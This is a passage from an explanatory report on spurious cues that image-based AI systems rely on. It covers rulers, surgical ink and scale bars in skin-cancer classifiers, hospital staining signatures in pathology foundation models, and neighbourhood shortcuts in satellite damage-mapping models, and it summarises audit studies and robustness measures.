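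Later accounts still implied a large effect, turning a tendency to score pictures with rulers somewhat higher into a claim that the network detected rulers instead of cancer. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a skin-cancer network found to "actually be looking for the presence of a ruler". Altmetric, a service that collects online mentions of research papers, lists a post claiming that "the model is using rulers to make predictions", and another in which the cardiologist Eric Topol calls the ruler the "classic medical neural net fake out".

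Some arithmetic shows how unlikely the stronger version is. Suppose a rule looks only for rulers, which appear in a share $p$ of the malignant pictures and a share $q$ of the benign ones. Its AUC is then

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q).$$

The Stanford network achieved an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.91 on each of its three diagnostic tasks. A network that looked only for rulers could match that only if rulers appeared in at least 82% of the malignant test pictures, and if the share were exactly 82%, none of the benign pictures could contain one. Novoa said nothing to suggest that rulers were so unevenly distributed, so the network was almost certainly responding to the lesions as well.

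In a clinic where doctors measure only suspicious moles, a ruler in the photo shows that a doctor was suspicious. If a network raises its score because of the ruler, a doctor who treats that score as a second opinion counts the same suspicion twice, a risk the hip fracture models also carried. Someone at home who puts a ruler next to a mole out of curiosity would also get a higher score, even though no doctor had found the mole suspicious.

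### Surgical ink

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg tested how ink on the skin affects a network's diagnoses. Doctors use gentian violet, a purple dye, to mark skin before surgery. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without ink, through a dermatoscope, a magnifier that shows deeper layers of the skin. They made a third set of images by cropping the ink out of the marked pictures by hand, then ran all three sets through a network approved as a medical device for the European market.

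Specificity was 84.1% on the unmarked pictures, 45.8% on the inked ones and 97.2% on the cropped ones.

| Pictures of the same 130 lesions | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Harmless moles flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink beside the lesion | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped away | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms and cut the share of flagged lesions that were melanomas from 56% to 28%. The network also caught one more melanoma, but that is little compensation, because a network that raises its scores for all lesions will flag more of them, whether or not they are melanomas.

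The AUC fell only slightly, but every lesion in the second set had ink, so the melanomas' scores rose along with the moles'. In a clinic where only some lesions carry ink, an inked mole could score higher than an unmarked melanoma. The AUC for separating unmarked melanomas from inked moles could be well below 0.922, as with the chest drains in Munich.

The second photograph may also have differed in some other way. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, say it is uncertain how well such networks cope with subtle differences between pictures of the same lesion. But small changes in angle or lighting would presumably push some moles over the threshold and others back under it, and would not produce a net increase of 41. Saliency maps also pointed to the ink.

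Removing the ink cannot be the only reason cropping reduced false alarms, because the cropped pictures produced fewer (3) than the pictures that had never had any ink (17). Perhaps something else in the surrounding skin was misleading the network, or perhaps the network does better when the lesion fills the frame.

The paper suggests that ink may have appeared more often beside melanomas in the more than 120,000 training pictures. This is plausible, since doctors ink the lesions they intend to cut out. The experiment proves that the network relies on ink, however it came to do so. The case for a learned shortcut is also stronger here than for the breast-screening product Mia, because there is an obvious reason for ink to accompany cancer.

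### Scale bars on Moleanalyzer pro

Two years later, the group studied scale bars, which closely resemble the ruler. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) tested Moleanalyzer pro, a product of the German company FotoFinder, in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They used 910 pictures of 130 lesions, with each lesion shown once without a scale bar and six times with digitally added bars from different manufacturers.

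Without a bar in the picture, the product flagged 20 of 23 melanomas and 13 of 107 harmless moles, a specificity of 87.9%. Two of the six bars made no significant difference to specificity. The other four cut it to between 0% and 43.9%, so the product flagged at least 60 of the 107 harmless moles with each of these bars, and all 107 with the worst one. Sensitivity never rose above 95.7% (22 of 23 melanomas), so even with the worst bar the product missed at least one melanoma.

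Two of the bars also significantly worsened the ranking of lesions, lowering the AUC from 0.953 to 0.848 and 0.520. An AUC of 0.520 is close to guessing, so with that bar in the image the product could barely tell a melanoma from a mole. Ink, by contrast, had mostly raised scores without changing the order of the lesions.

The researchers added the bars by computer and changed nothing else in the pictures, so the bars must have caused the false alarms. It is less clear that the product had learned to associate rulers with cancer. If it had learned this about rulers in general, all six designs would probably have caused false alarms. Some of the designs may have appeared beside melanomas in its training images, or it may respond erratically to shapes that were rare in those images. In either case, its output depends on an object that is not evidence of cancer, and a patient could have an unnecessary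 operation as a result.

The network in the ink study may not have been Moleanalyzer pro exactly as FotoFinder sold it. The abstract describes it as approved for the European market but does not name a product. Both studies have the same German trial number and the same mix of 107 moles and 23 melanomas, so they probably used the same lesions. But the AUC on clean pictures was 0.969 in 2019 and 0.953 in 2021, and a change of threshold cannot explain the difference because AUC does not depend on the threshold. The training set had also grown from more than 120,000 pictures to more than 150,000. The group most likely tested two versions of one product. This report therefore counts both cases as marketed products, with some doubt about the version in the first. Neither study documents the network's use in real decisions.

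The Heidelberg group advised users to keep ink out of pictures meant for the network, and to keep scale bars out too unless someone has taken specific measures against their effects. This advice is easy to follow for new pictures, but harder for a clinic's archive or for a doctor who needs the scale bar to see whether a mole has grown.

FotoFinder lists the scale-bar study among the references on its website. Its product page for *Moleanalyzer pro* now advertises a heatmap, or coloured saliency map, which the company says helps users see whether "artifacts may have influenced" the score. Only the online version has this feature. A heatmap should be reasonably good at exposing ink or a scale bar, since both have a definite location in the image. But it doesn't correct the score, so a busy doctor still has to notice that the wrong area is highlighted and discount the score.

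### An audit of five classifiers

Ink and scale bars were cues that the Heidelberg group already suspected. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, searched for cues without a list of suspects. Alex DeGrave had earlier led the study of markers and borders in COVID-19 models. This time the team examined five skin-cancer classifiers:

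- DeepDerm, an existing reconstruction of the 2017 Stanford network, trained on the same pictures
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier whose developers had published the trained model
- Scanoma, a phone app with a free AI assessment and a paid human one
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection, another free phone app
- a smaller version of the winning entry in the 2020 SIIM-ISIC melanoma competition, with three networks in place of the original ninety

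The researchers chose these systems partly because developers of other prominent systems declined to share their trained models. ModelDerm's developers declined to share their latest version because they planned to commercialise it, and a later version than the audited one has the European CE mark. The researchers extracted the two apps' models from their Android installation files without the developers' help.

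The audit first tested the accuracy of the five classifiers on 282 pictures from Stanford clinics that had not been public when the team obtained the classifiers. None did satisfactorily, possibly because the pictures covered a wide range of skin tones and many difficult lesions.

To find out what the classifiers responded to, the team trained a separate image-generating network for each combination of classifier and image collection. One collection was dermoscopic and the other came from ordinary cameras. The network turned each image into two counterfactual images, which are versions meant to make the classifier label one as benign and the other as malignant, with as little else changed as possible.

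Two dermatologists then interpreted the pairs. They first discarded pairs with visible flaws, which left 192 lesions with a usable pair for all five classifiers, or 960 pairs. For each pair, they judged which picture looked more like a melanoma and described every difference they could see, without knowing which classifier the pair came from or which picture it had called malignant. They described the first hundred pairs in their own words, and the team then grouped these descriptions into a standard list. The dermatologists could still add new terms, so the results could include cues that nobody had anticipated.

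The most common difference, seen in most pairs for all five classifiers, was that one version of the lesion was darker. The classifiers usually treated the darker version as malignant. This is reassuring, because dermatologists also use darkness as a sign of malignancy. But the healthy skin around the lesion and the colour of the whole picture often differed too.

More visible skin grooves pushed Scanoma and ModelDerm towards "benign" but rarely had this effect on the other three classifiers. A pinker picture affected most of the classifiers, but in different directions, pushing DeepDerm towards "benign" and Scanoma towards "malignant". The dermatologists noted the pink tint most often for the SIIM-ISIC model, in 42% of its pairs. That model also responded to darker pictures and cooler colours.

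| System | Level of deployment | Background skin texture | Colour balance or lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Research model | Rarely | Yes |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Research model; a later version is marketed | Yes | Not singled out |
| Scanoma | Marketed product | Yes | Yes |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Marketed product | Rarely | Not singled out |
| SIIM-ISIC model | Research model | Rarely | Yes |

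Two systems used texture and at least three used colour, with Scanoma in both groups. Four of the five used at least one of these cues. Smart Skin Cancer Detection used neither, but every classifier in the audit responded to darker skin around the lesion.

The evidence is strongest for colour. A generator may change several things in a picture at once, so DeGrave and colleagues also shifted the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic pictures directly and reran the classifiers. Making the pictures pinker again moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1, which could change the result in a borderline case but not in a confident one. Scanoma's users take pictures with a phone, not a dermatoscope, so this test does not show how large the effect would be for them.

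Skin texture is a weaker case because the team could not edit it separately and it may not be spurious. Grooves can indicate a lesion's location on the body, the patient's age and how much sun the skin has had, all of which can be relevant to the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues call such features debatable, whereas they regard dependence on colour balance as almost certainly undesirable. Still, Scanoma misclassified one harmless lesion as a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

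The response to dark background skin is more worrying. In ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion consistently made the classifiers more likely to predict "malignant". The effect was strongest in the SIIM-ISIC model, which was trained only on light skin. A model that had learned the real association between lighter skin and melanoma would be less likely to predict malignancy on darker skin. The generated images do not show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, shadow or exposure. Sometimes only the edge of the lesion was darkened, which in effect made the lesion bigger. But cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly, so even a dependence on exposure could affect dark-skinned patients more.

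DeGrave and colleagues do not mention rulers among the features DeepDerm responded to, although DeepDerm has the same training data as the Stanford network in Novoa's story. This is weak evidence that DeepDerm ignores rulers. The researchers say that their method reveals little about features that seldom appear in the pictures examined, and the generator may rarely draw a ruler because it must keep each picture close to the original.

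The audit also suggests a limit of heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's score. A tint covers the whole image, and pigment colour and skin texture overlap with other features, so a heatmap can't isolate them. A Moleanalyzer user could use a heatmap to catch the influence of a scale bar but miss that the lighting had changed the score.

It can be hard to tell whether such results apply to a system in use, as ModelDerm shows. The audit documented a response to skin texture in the 2018 version. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* describes a study at two Korean hospitals in 2020 in which doctors used a 2019 build on patients with suspected skin cancer. The software suggested three diagnoses and gave a malignancy score. Developers can remove or introduce a shortcut between versions, and nobody has shown that the 2019 build responds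 to texture as the 2018 version does.

### Ink and body site in multimodal models

Large multimodal models take both images and text and answer in words, so they can fail in more ways. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) reports that such models did much worse on real consultations than on public test sets. The referring doctor's notes improved their accuracy, but the models often relied on notes that were incomplete or misleading. This is over-reliance on legitimate evidence rather than use of a spurious cue, although, as with the ruler, the model is relying on another doctor's judgment.

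The most detailed work on cues in the picture itself is *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, February 2026). Earlier research had found that adding a few worked examples to the question made GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, better at spotting malignant lesions on dark skin and worse at spotting them on light skin. Explaining this requires access to the model's internal calculations, which OpenAI does not provide. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues therefore looked for an open model that behaved the same way and found OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, a research model. They also studied a related model, OpenFlamingo-4B.

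Their method starts from a list of about 20,000 common English words plus terms from dermatology. A separate model scores how well each word fits each picture. For every word $k$, the researchers then find the direction $v_k$ in OpenFlamingo's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that best tracks those scores. Finally they calculate how much a small push in that direction would change $S$, the logarithm of the probability that the model answers "malignant":

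$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \langle \nabla_{a_i} S(a_i),\, v_k\rangle,$$

where $a_i$ stands for the activations on picture $i$ of $N$. A positive $\psi_k$ means that more of the concept makes "malignant" more likely.

The calculation is meant to separate the features a model uses from those that merely accompany its answers. To test this, the researchers trained models on artificial pictures with a spurious feature whose link to the right answer reversed in the test pictures. The researchers' method identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of trials, compared with 18% for a method based on correlation alone. Their method did not work for features defined by position, such as left against right, so it would be poor at finding a watermark that always sits in one corner.

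In OpenFlamingo-4B, the words that lowered the chance of "malignant" included "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The pictures that best matched these words showed faces, necks and scalps. When the researchers generated pictures with those backgrounds and others with plain skin, the model gave the pictures of faces, necks and scalps a lower probability of malignancy. This is less clearly a shortcut than ink is, because body site can be real evidence in dermatology and a generated face differs from generated plain skin in many ways besides location. Still, the model could miss cancers on the head.

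The ink result came from the 3B model. The concepts that raised its chance of answering "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots of bleeding under the skin). The researchers looked at the matching pictures and saw the blue and purple marks that dermatologists draw before a biopsy, not tattoos or bleeding. To confirm the effect, they drew similar dots on generated pictures of plain skin, and the model became more likely to answer "malignant".

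When the question included no worked examples, the dots had an effect in images of both light and dark skin. With examples, the effect persisted on dark skin but disappeared on light skin, as expected from the concept scores. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the example pictures may have contained different amounts of ink for different skin tones, but they did not establish the reason. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o responds to ink in the same way, and the two OpenFlamingo models are not products.

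The Heidelberg group could test its network by comparing its output on a picture with ink and one without, but with a multimodal model, the result of this test can reverse depending on what else the user includes in the prompt. For example, a tester who used only images of light skin and always included worked examples would have concluded that OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct ignores ink.

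## Which spurious cues have been found in pathology systems?

The best-documented spurious cue in pathology is the distinctive look each laboratory gives its slides. It affects the whole image, so it can't be cropped out like ink or a scale bar. The evidence for it comes from research models.

### How a laboratory leaves its signature

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at a thin slice of tissue under a microscope. Laboratory staff first freeze the sample, or preserve it in formalin and embed it in paraffin wax. They then cut a slice, lay it on glass and stain it with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces the digital image that a model analyzes.

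*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) explains that each step in preparing and scanning a slide leaves traces. Freezing and formalin distort tissue in different ways. The colours depend on the stain's recipe and how long the slide spends in it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and image files differ in compression. Hospitals also treat different patients, so some of the differences between their slides are biological.

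As with the pneumonia models, a model can use the signature as a shortcut only if it correlates with the correct answer, for example because one hospital sends mostly malignant samples and another mostly benign ones.

### Hospital signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Howard and colleagues looked for this problem in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of more than 20,000 slide images from 24 tumour types, with genetic and clinical records. Hundreds of sites supplied the tissue. Many research groups have trained pathology models on TCGA, and several never tested them on slides from anywhere else.

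The researchers trained separate networks for six cancers to identify which hospital had submitted a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. Networks given only clinical facts about the patient and tumour averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of this performance.

Even the output of a network that has never trained on tissue can reveal which institution a slide came from. Dehkharghanian and colleagues (2023), in *Biased data, biased AI*, ran 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions through a network trained on pictures of non-medical objects. They could identify the institution from its output with 70% accuracy, compared with more than 86% for a network of the same design trained on TCGA to recognise cancer types. The second network may have learned to use the institutions as a cue, or it may have become better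 at describing tissue.

Developers often try to remove the signature with colour normalisation, which shifts every image towards standard colours. This didn't work well when Howard and colleagues tried several methods, including conversion to greyscale. The average AUC for recognising the hospital stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Measures of texture still differed widely between hospitals after normalisation.

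They also ran a simulation to separate the effects of the laboratory from those of the patients. Using slides from 69 breast cancer patients at one hospital, they trained networks to pick out 23 of the patients. When all 23 carried an artificial staining flaw, the AUC was 1.00, and no normalisation method brought it below 0.934. Real differences in tumour type among the 23 also helped the networks, but mattered much less once the staining flaw was present.

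#### Keeping hospitals apart in training and testing

A network's ability to recognise which hospital a slide came from does not prove that a cancer model uses that information, so Howard and colleagues compared two ways of testing the same kind of model. Both divide the slides into three groups, train on two and test on the third, then repeat until each group has been used for testing. The ordinary method spreads each hospital's slides over all three groups. Their proposed method, preserved-site cross-validation, puts all of each hospital's slides in one group, so no model is tested on slides from a hospital used in its training.

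The difficulty is that hospitals differ in how many patients have the trait of interest, so a careless division could put nearly all of them in one group. Howard and colleagues treat the division as a quadratic programming problem. One way to write it is

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{f=1}^{3}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{s} n_{sc}\,x_{sf}-\frac{N_c}{3}\Big)^2,$$

where $x_{sf}$ is 1 if hospital $s$ goes into group $f$ and 0 otherwise, $n_{sc}$ is the number of patients at that hospital with value $c$ of the trait, and $N_c$ is the total number with that value. Each hospital must go into exactly one group. For 32 of 58 traits, the solution was as well balanced as the ordinary division. It was badly unbalanced for 7, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

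Across the 58 traits, the average AUC fell by 0.069 when the hospitals were kept apart. The ordinary method had suggested that models could predict 56 of the traits. Of those, 51 had a lower AUC under the new method, and 20 could no longer be predicted.

| Trait the model predicts | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
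| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Performance mostly stayed the same for traits with a clear visible basis. It did not drop for the grade of head and neck tumours, which pathologists already read from the slide. The traits for which performance dropped sharply tended to be ones that no pathologist can see, where a model would be most useful.

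Some of the loss may have other causes. A model can do worse on unfamiliar staining even if it never used staining as a cue. The separation can also discard a real biological association that exists at only one hospital. Some of the mutations were rare, so chance affects their scores, perhaps including the AUCs well below 0.5.

The most direct evidence of a shortcut comes from the University of Chicago, the only hospital in the breast cancer set where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained on other slides from Chicago wrongly assigned African ancestry to its patients of European ancestry more often than models trained without Chicago slides. This would be expected if the models had learned to associate Chicago's staining with African ancestry. But the test covered only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

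With the best colour normalisation method, the models apparently relied less on the hospital as a cue, although the hospitals were still easy to recognise. When the hospitals were kept apart, 17.5% of the predictable traits became undetectable with this method, compared with 36% without normalisation.

### Pretrained pathology models in 2025 and 2026

Howard's group trained a separate network for every task. By 2025 the dominant approach was to start from a large pretrained encoder, often called a foundation model. The encoder learns from very large numbers of unlabelled tissue images to turn each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, so that similar patches get similar lists. A developer then trains a small classifier on those numbers. Many systems can therefore use the same encoder, and a weakness in it can affect all of them.

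Training an encoder on a large amount of varied material may not remove the laboratory signature, because this kind of training rewards the encoder for capturing any recurring difference between images, whether biological or technical. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found distinct hospital signatures in the output of such encoders.

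#### The robustness index

The next step was to measure whether the signature outweighs the biology. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took 2,000 TCGA patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar numbers, its nearest neighbours, and computed

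$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same medical centre}},$$

with both counts summed over all patches. A robustness index above 1 means that cancer type shapes the encoder's output more than the centre does. Of ten public encoders, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2. The lowest score they report is 0.74, for Phikon-v2.

They also checked whether this affects diagnoses. They used the neighbours to classify patches and examined the cases where this confused breast and colon cancer. All five centres had supplied slides of both cancers, so if the centre made no difference, a fifth of the neighbours responsible for a mistake would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the same centre more than 95% of the time.

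The original index is a rather blunt measure, because a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides and pulls the ratio towards 1. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised version in PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 centres. The revised index counts only neighbours with the same biology from another centre and neighbours with different biology from the same centre. The score is the first group's share of the total, so 0.5 means the two groups are equal in number and 1 is a perfect score.

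Kömen and colleagues found deficits in all 20 encoders they tested, but the standard was demanding, since it means only that none scored perfectly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports that scores in their 2025 preprint ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. At 0.877, biology outweighs the medical centre by about seven to one.

In one example, a classifier built on one of the encoders confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had associated the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. The example comes from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work.

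#### A score for every patch

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that the revised index is also flawed because it ignores the many patches with neither kind of informative neighbour close by. On Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients at five Dutch centres, only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the index, and the set of contributing patches varied with the encoder.

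Their alternative searches outward from every patch until it has found five neighbours of each kind. Let $d_{\text{bio}}$ be the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other centres, and $d_{\text{centre}}$ the average distance to the five nearest with different biology from the same centre. The patch's margin is

$$m = \frac{d_{\text{centre}} - d_{\text{bio}}}{d_{\text{centre}} + d_{\text{bio}}}.$$

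If the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The best median margin on Camelyon was also 0.2, and the worst was −0.44, for Hibou-L. For a typical patch in Hibou-L, tissue with the wrong diagnosis from the same hospital was less than half as far away as tissue with the right diagnosis from another hospital.

| Study and test images | Models tested | What counts as failing | Failed |
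|---|---|---|---|
| de Jong and colleagues, TCGA | 10 | Robustness index not above 1 | 9 |
| Kömen and colleagues, PathoROB | 20 | Any deficit in robustness | 20 |
| Grisi and colleagues, Camelyon | 20 | Median margin below 0 | 7 |
| Grisi and colleagues, TCGA | 20 | Median margin below 0 | 1 |
| Grisi and colleagues, oesophageal cancer | 20 | Median margin below 0 | 0 |
| Grisi and colleagues, each of those three sets | 20 | Average margin of the worst tenth of patches below 0 | 20 |
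| Grisi and colleagues, prostate biopsies | 4 (whole-slide models) | Median margin below 0 | 3 |

These counts depend heavily on the measure. On the same archive, TCGA, nine in ten encoders failed de Jong's test and one in twenty failed Grisi's. Eight of the nine that failed de Jong's test were also in Grisi's, and at least seven of those eight passed it. The two groups used different formulas and also selected different cancers and centres.

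Ordinary accuracy did not reveal reliance on spurious cues. On Camelyon, a simple classifier could tell tumour from normal tissue with about 97% accuracy using either Hibou-L or another encoder called CONCH, yet the median margin was −0.44 for Hibou-L and 0.20 for CONCH. An encoder trained on everyday photographs had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders, although it was somewhat worse at recognising tumours.

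A negative margin means that an encoder makes a shortcut easy to use, but a classifier built on it may not use it. Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts lost accuracy by training simple classifiers on sets in which the centre predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. Classifiers built on encoders with higher margins kept more of their accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. The margin is therefore a good guide to how much accuracy a classifier will lose if its training data contain the cue, but it doesn't measure how often real training data contain it.

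#### Attempts to remove the signature

De Jong and colleagues doubted that the signature could be cleanly removed after training. Hospitals treat different patients, so the numbers that encode the centre probably also encode some biological information. Kömen and colleagues found that correcting the images or the encoder's output reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

Further training of the encoder seems to work better. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) did this for ten encoders and raised the average robustness index on PathoROB from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, whose five centres contributed no data to the extra training, the number of encoders scoring below 0.5 fell from four to one. The remaining one, Phikon, rose from 0.011 to 0.244. Average performance on other pathology tasks also mostly improved, so at least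 on these tests the encoders did not lose useful biological information. The researchers work for Waiv, a company that publishes encoders, and used the index that Grisi and colleagues criticise, so a test with the newer margin would be useful.

Size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pretrained models on eleven realistic image disturbances. They conclude that these newer models' gains over older networks were all real, but that medium-sized models did as well as larger ones or better.

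### Pen marks on slides

Pathologists routinely outline cancerous regions in pen on the glass slide, for example to show which tissue should go for molecular testing (Schüffler, Yarlagadda and colleagues, *Overcoming an annotation hurdle*). If nobody wipes the slide before scanning, the ink appears in the image. *Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning* (Maleki, Afshari and colleagues, 2020) reports that ink affects about 12% of the slides in TCGA.

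Pen ink on slides could easily become a spurious cue. Lucassen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* that ink tends to lie next to the tissue that matters, whereas dust and air bubbles land at random. A model that learned to rely on ink would lose that cue in practice if it read slides before a pathologist had marked them.

These three papers describe the ink or ways to detect it, but none measures how much it changes a classifier's diagnosis, so they don't show whether any model has learned to rely on it. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for surgical ink in dermatology, where the Heidelberg group photographed the same moles with and without ink. An equivalent experiment in pathology would be cheap, since it would only involve scanning a marked slide, wiping off the ink and scanning it again.

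Pen marks on slides do not always produce a shortcut. In *Weakly supervised detection and classification of basal cell carcinoma using graph-transformer*, a study of a common skin cancer, every slide had pen marks. But the software that cut the slides into patches did not recognise the marks as tissue and left them out, so the model never trained on them.

### Tumour traits that stand in for a molecular marker

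Some pathology models aim to replace a laboratory test by predicting a molecular marker, such as a gene mutation, from the ordinary stained slide. They can base the prediction on another trait of the tumour that often accompanies the marker. In 2026 Muhammad Dawood and colleagues published a study of this problem in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. It covered more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*.

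The university's main example is the BRAF gene. BRAF mutations often occur in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which faulty DNA repair leaves errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A model can learn to recognise MSI and predict a BRAF mutation from it.

A model that relies on MSI to predict BRAF mutations can perform well overall but no better than chance among tumours with MSI. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tumours, 200 have MSI. Half of those 200 have a BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of the other 800. A model that flags all and only the tumours with MSI catches 100 of the 140 mutations and correctly clears 760 of the 860 tumours without one, which gives it an AUC of 0.80. Among the tumours with MSI, its AUC is 0.5 because it flags every one.

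Dawood and colleagues looked for this by testing models within subgroups, such as only tumours with MSI or only high-grade breast cancers, and found that accuracy fell substantially. They also compared the models with a simpler predictor that used only tumour grade, which pathologists already record. For certain tasks, the models were right just over 80% of the time, and grade alone was right about 75% of the time.

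Testing a model on hospitals it was not trained on would not expose this shortcut. In Howard's study, both BRAF status and MSI in colorectal cancer remained detectable under preserved-site cross-validation, as expected if the two occur together at every hospital.

MSI is also less clearly spurious than a stain or a pen mark, because it is a real property of the tumour and evidence about BRAF. But a doctor who already has the MSI result learns nothing more from a model that detects only MSI, and could choose the wrong treatment by mistaking the model's output for a measurement of the gene. Some mutations may leave no visible trace of their own, in which case any model could find at most a proxy in the image.

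### Authorised products

None of these studies tested an authorised pathology product or identified one that relies on a spurious cue. This is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders have published little about such products. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* (Matthews, McGenity and colleagues, 2024) identified 26 of them on the European and British markets and reported few sources of independent evidence. Twenty-four had reached the market through self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the rules.

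Manufacturers may have done more testing than they have published. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology*, a review of AI for diagnosing mouth disease, reports that many commercial algorithms and company-led evaluations remain unpublished or only partly accessible. It warns that the published record may over-represent systems that perform well.

An outsider could look for a laboratory signature without access to a product's code or training data. They could scan the same glass slides on two machines, or have two laboratories stain neighbouring slices of the same tumour, and check whether the product's answer changes even though the biology is the same. As with the breast-screening product Mia, a change would prove that the product is sensitive to the images' appearance, but not that it has learned a shortcut.

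## Which spurious cues have been found in systems that read satellite and aerial images?

Relief agencies use satellite images to map damaged buildings after an earthquake or a storm. The models that draw these maps often base a building's damage rating on the state of its neighbours. Researchers have demonstrated this shortcut in the winning entry of a US government competition, and responders have used the competition's top entries in real disasters.

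### Judging the street instead of the building

Most research on damage mapping uses xBD, a public dataset of satellite images from before and after 19 disasters. Its labels sort about 850,000 buildings into four levels: no damage, minor damage, major damage and destroyed.

Neighbouring buildings tend to have similar damage because they usually face the same shaking, wind or fire, and often share a type of construction. Of the 53,850 buildings in xBD's test set, 80% have the same damage level as at least three quarters of their neighbours. A model can therefore score well by predicting a building's damage mostly from its surroundings.

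In *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models rely on neighbouring buildings to judge a building's damage. They first grouped the test buildings by whether they matched the other buildings within 64 pixels, or about 30 metres. A damaged building counted as isolated if fewer than a quarter of its neighbours were damaged, and an intact building counted as isolated if at least three quarters of its neighbours were damaged. The test set had only 704 isolated damaged buildings and 544 isolated intact ones. Another 694 damaged buildings had damaged neighbours but mostly differed from them in damage level. Together these buildings make up 3.6% of the test set, so a model that got them all wrong would lose only 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

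On buildings that matched their neighbours, the nine models chose the right damage level 94% to 96% of the time. But they missed between a third and a half of the isolated damaged buildings, and classified 22% to 43% of the isolated intact ones as damaged. These errors were not apparent from the overall scores. The winner of the xView2 competition, which used xBD, had the highest overall score of the nine but ranked fifth on isolated buildings.

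Isolated damage might be harder to see, so Guo and colleagues also moved buildings. They took 500 damaged buildings with damaged neighbours and 500 intact buildings with intact neighbours, and pasted each onto vacant ground in another image, where the surrounding buildings were either all intact or all badly damaged. Moving a building didn't change its pixels in either the "before" or the "after" picture, so a model that judged only the building would have given the same answer in both locations.

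| Model | Isolated damaged buildings detected | Damaged buildings still called damaged after a move among intact ones | Intact buildings called damaged after a move among damaged ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeOS (R101) | 50% | 16% | 82% |
| ChangeOS (Swin-T) | 57% | 17% | 76% |
| xView2 first place | 60% | 20% | 87% |
| ChangeStar | 65% | 11% | 86% |
| Strong Baseline | 68% | 21% | 78% |
| DisasterAdaptiveNet | 65% | 23% | 73% |
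| MambaBDA-S | 61% | 16% | 78% |
| Damage-TriageFormer | 63% | No figure | No figure |
| KR-GAT | 56% | No figure | No figure |

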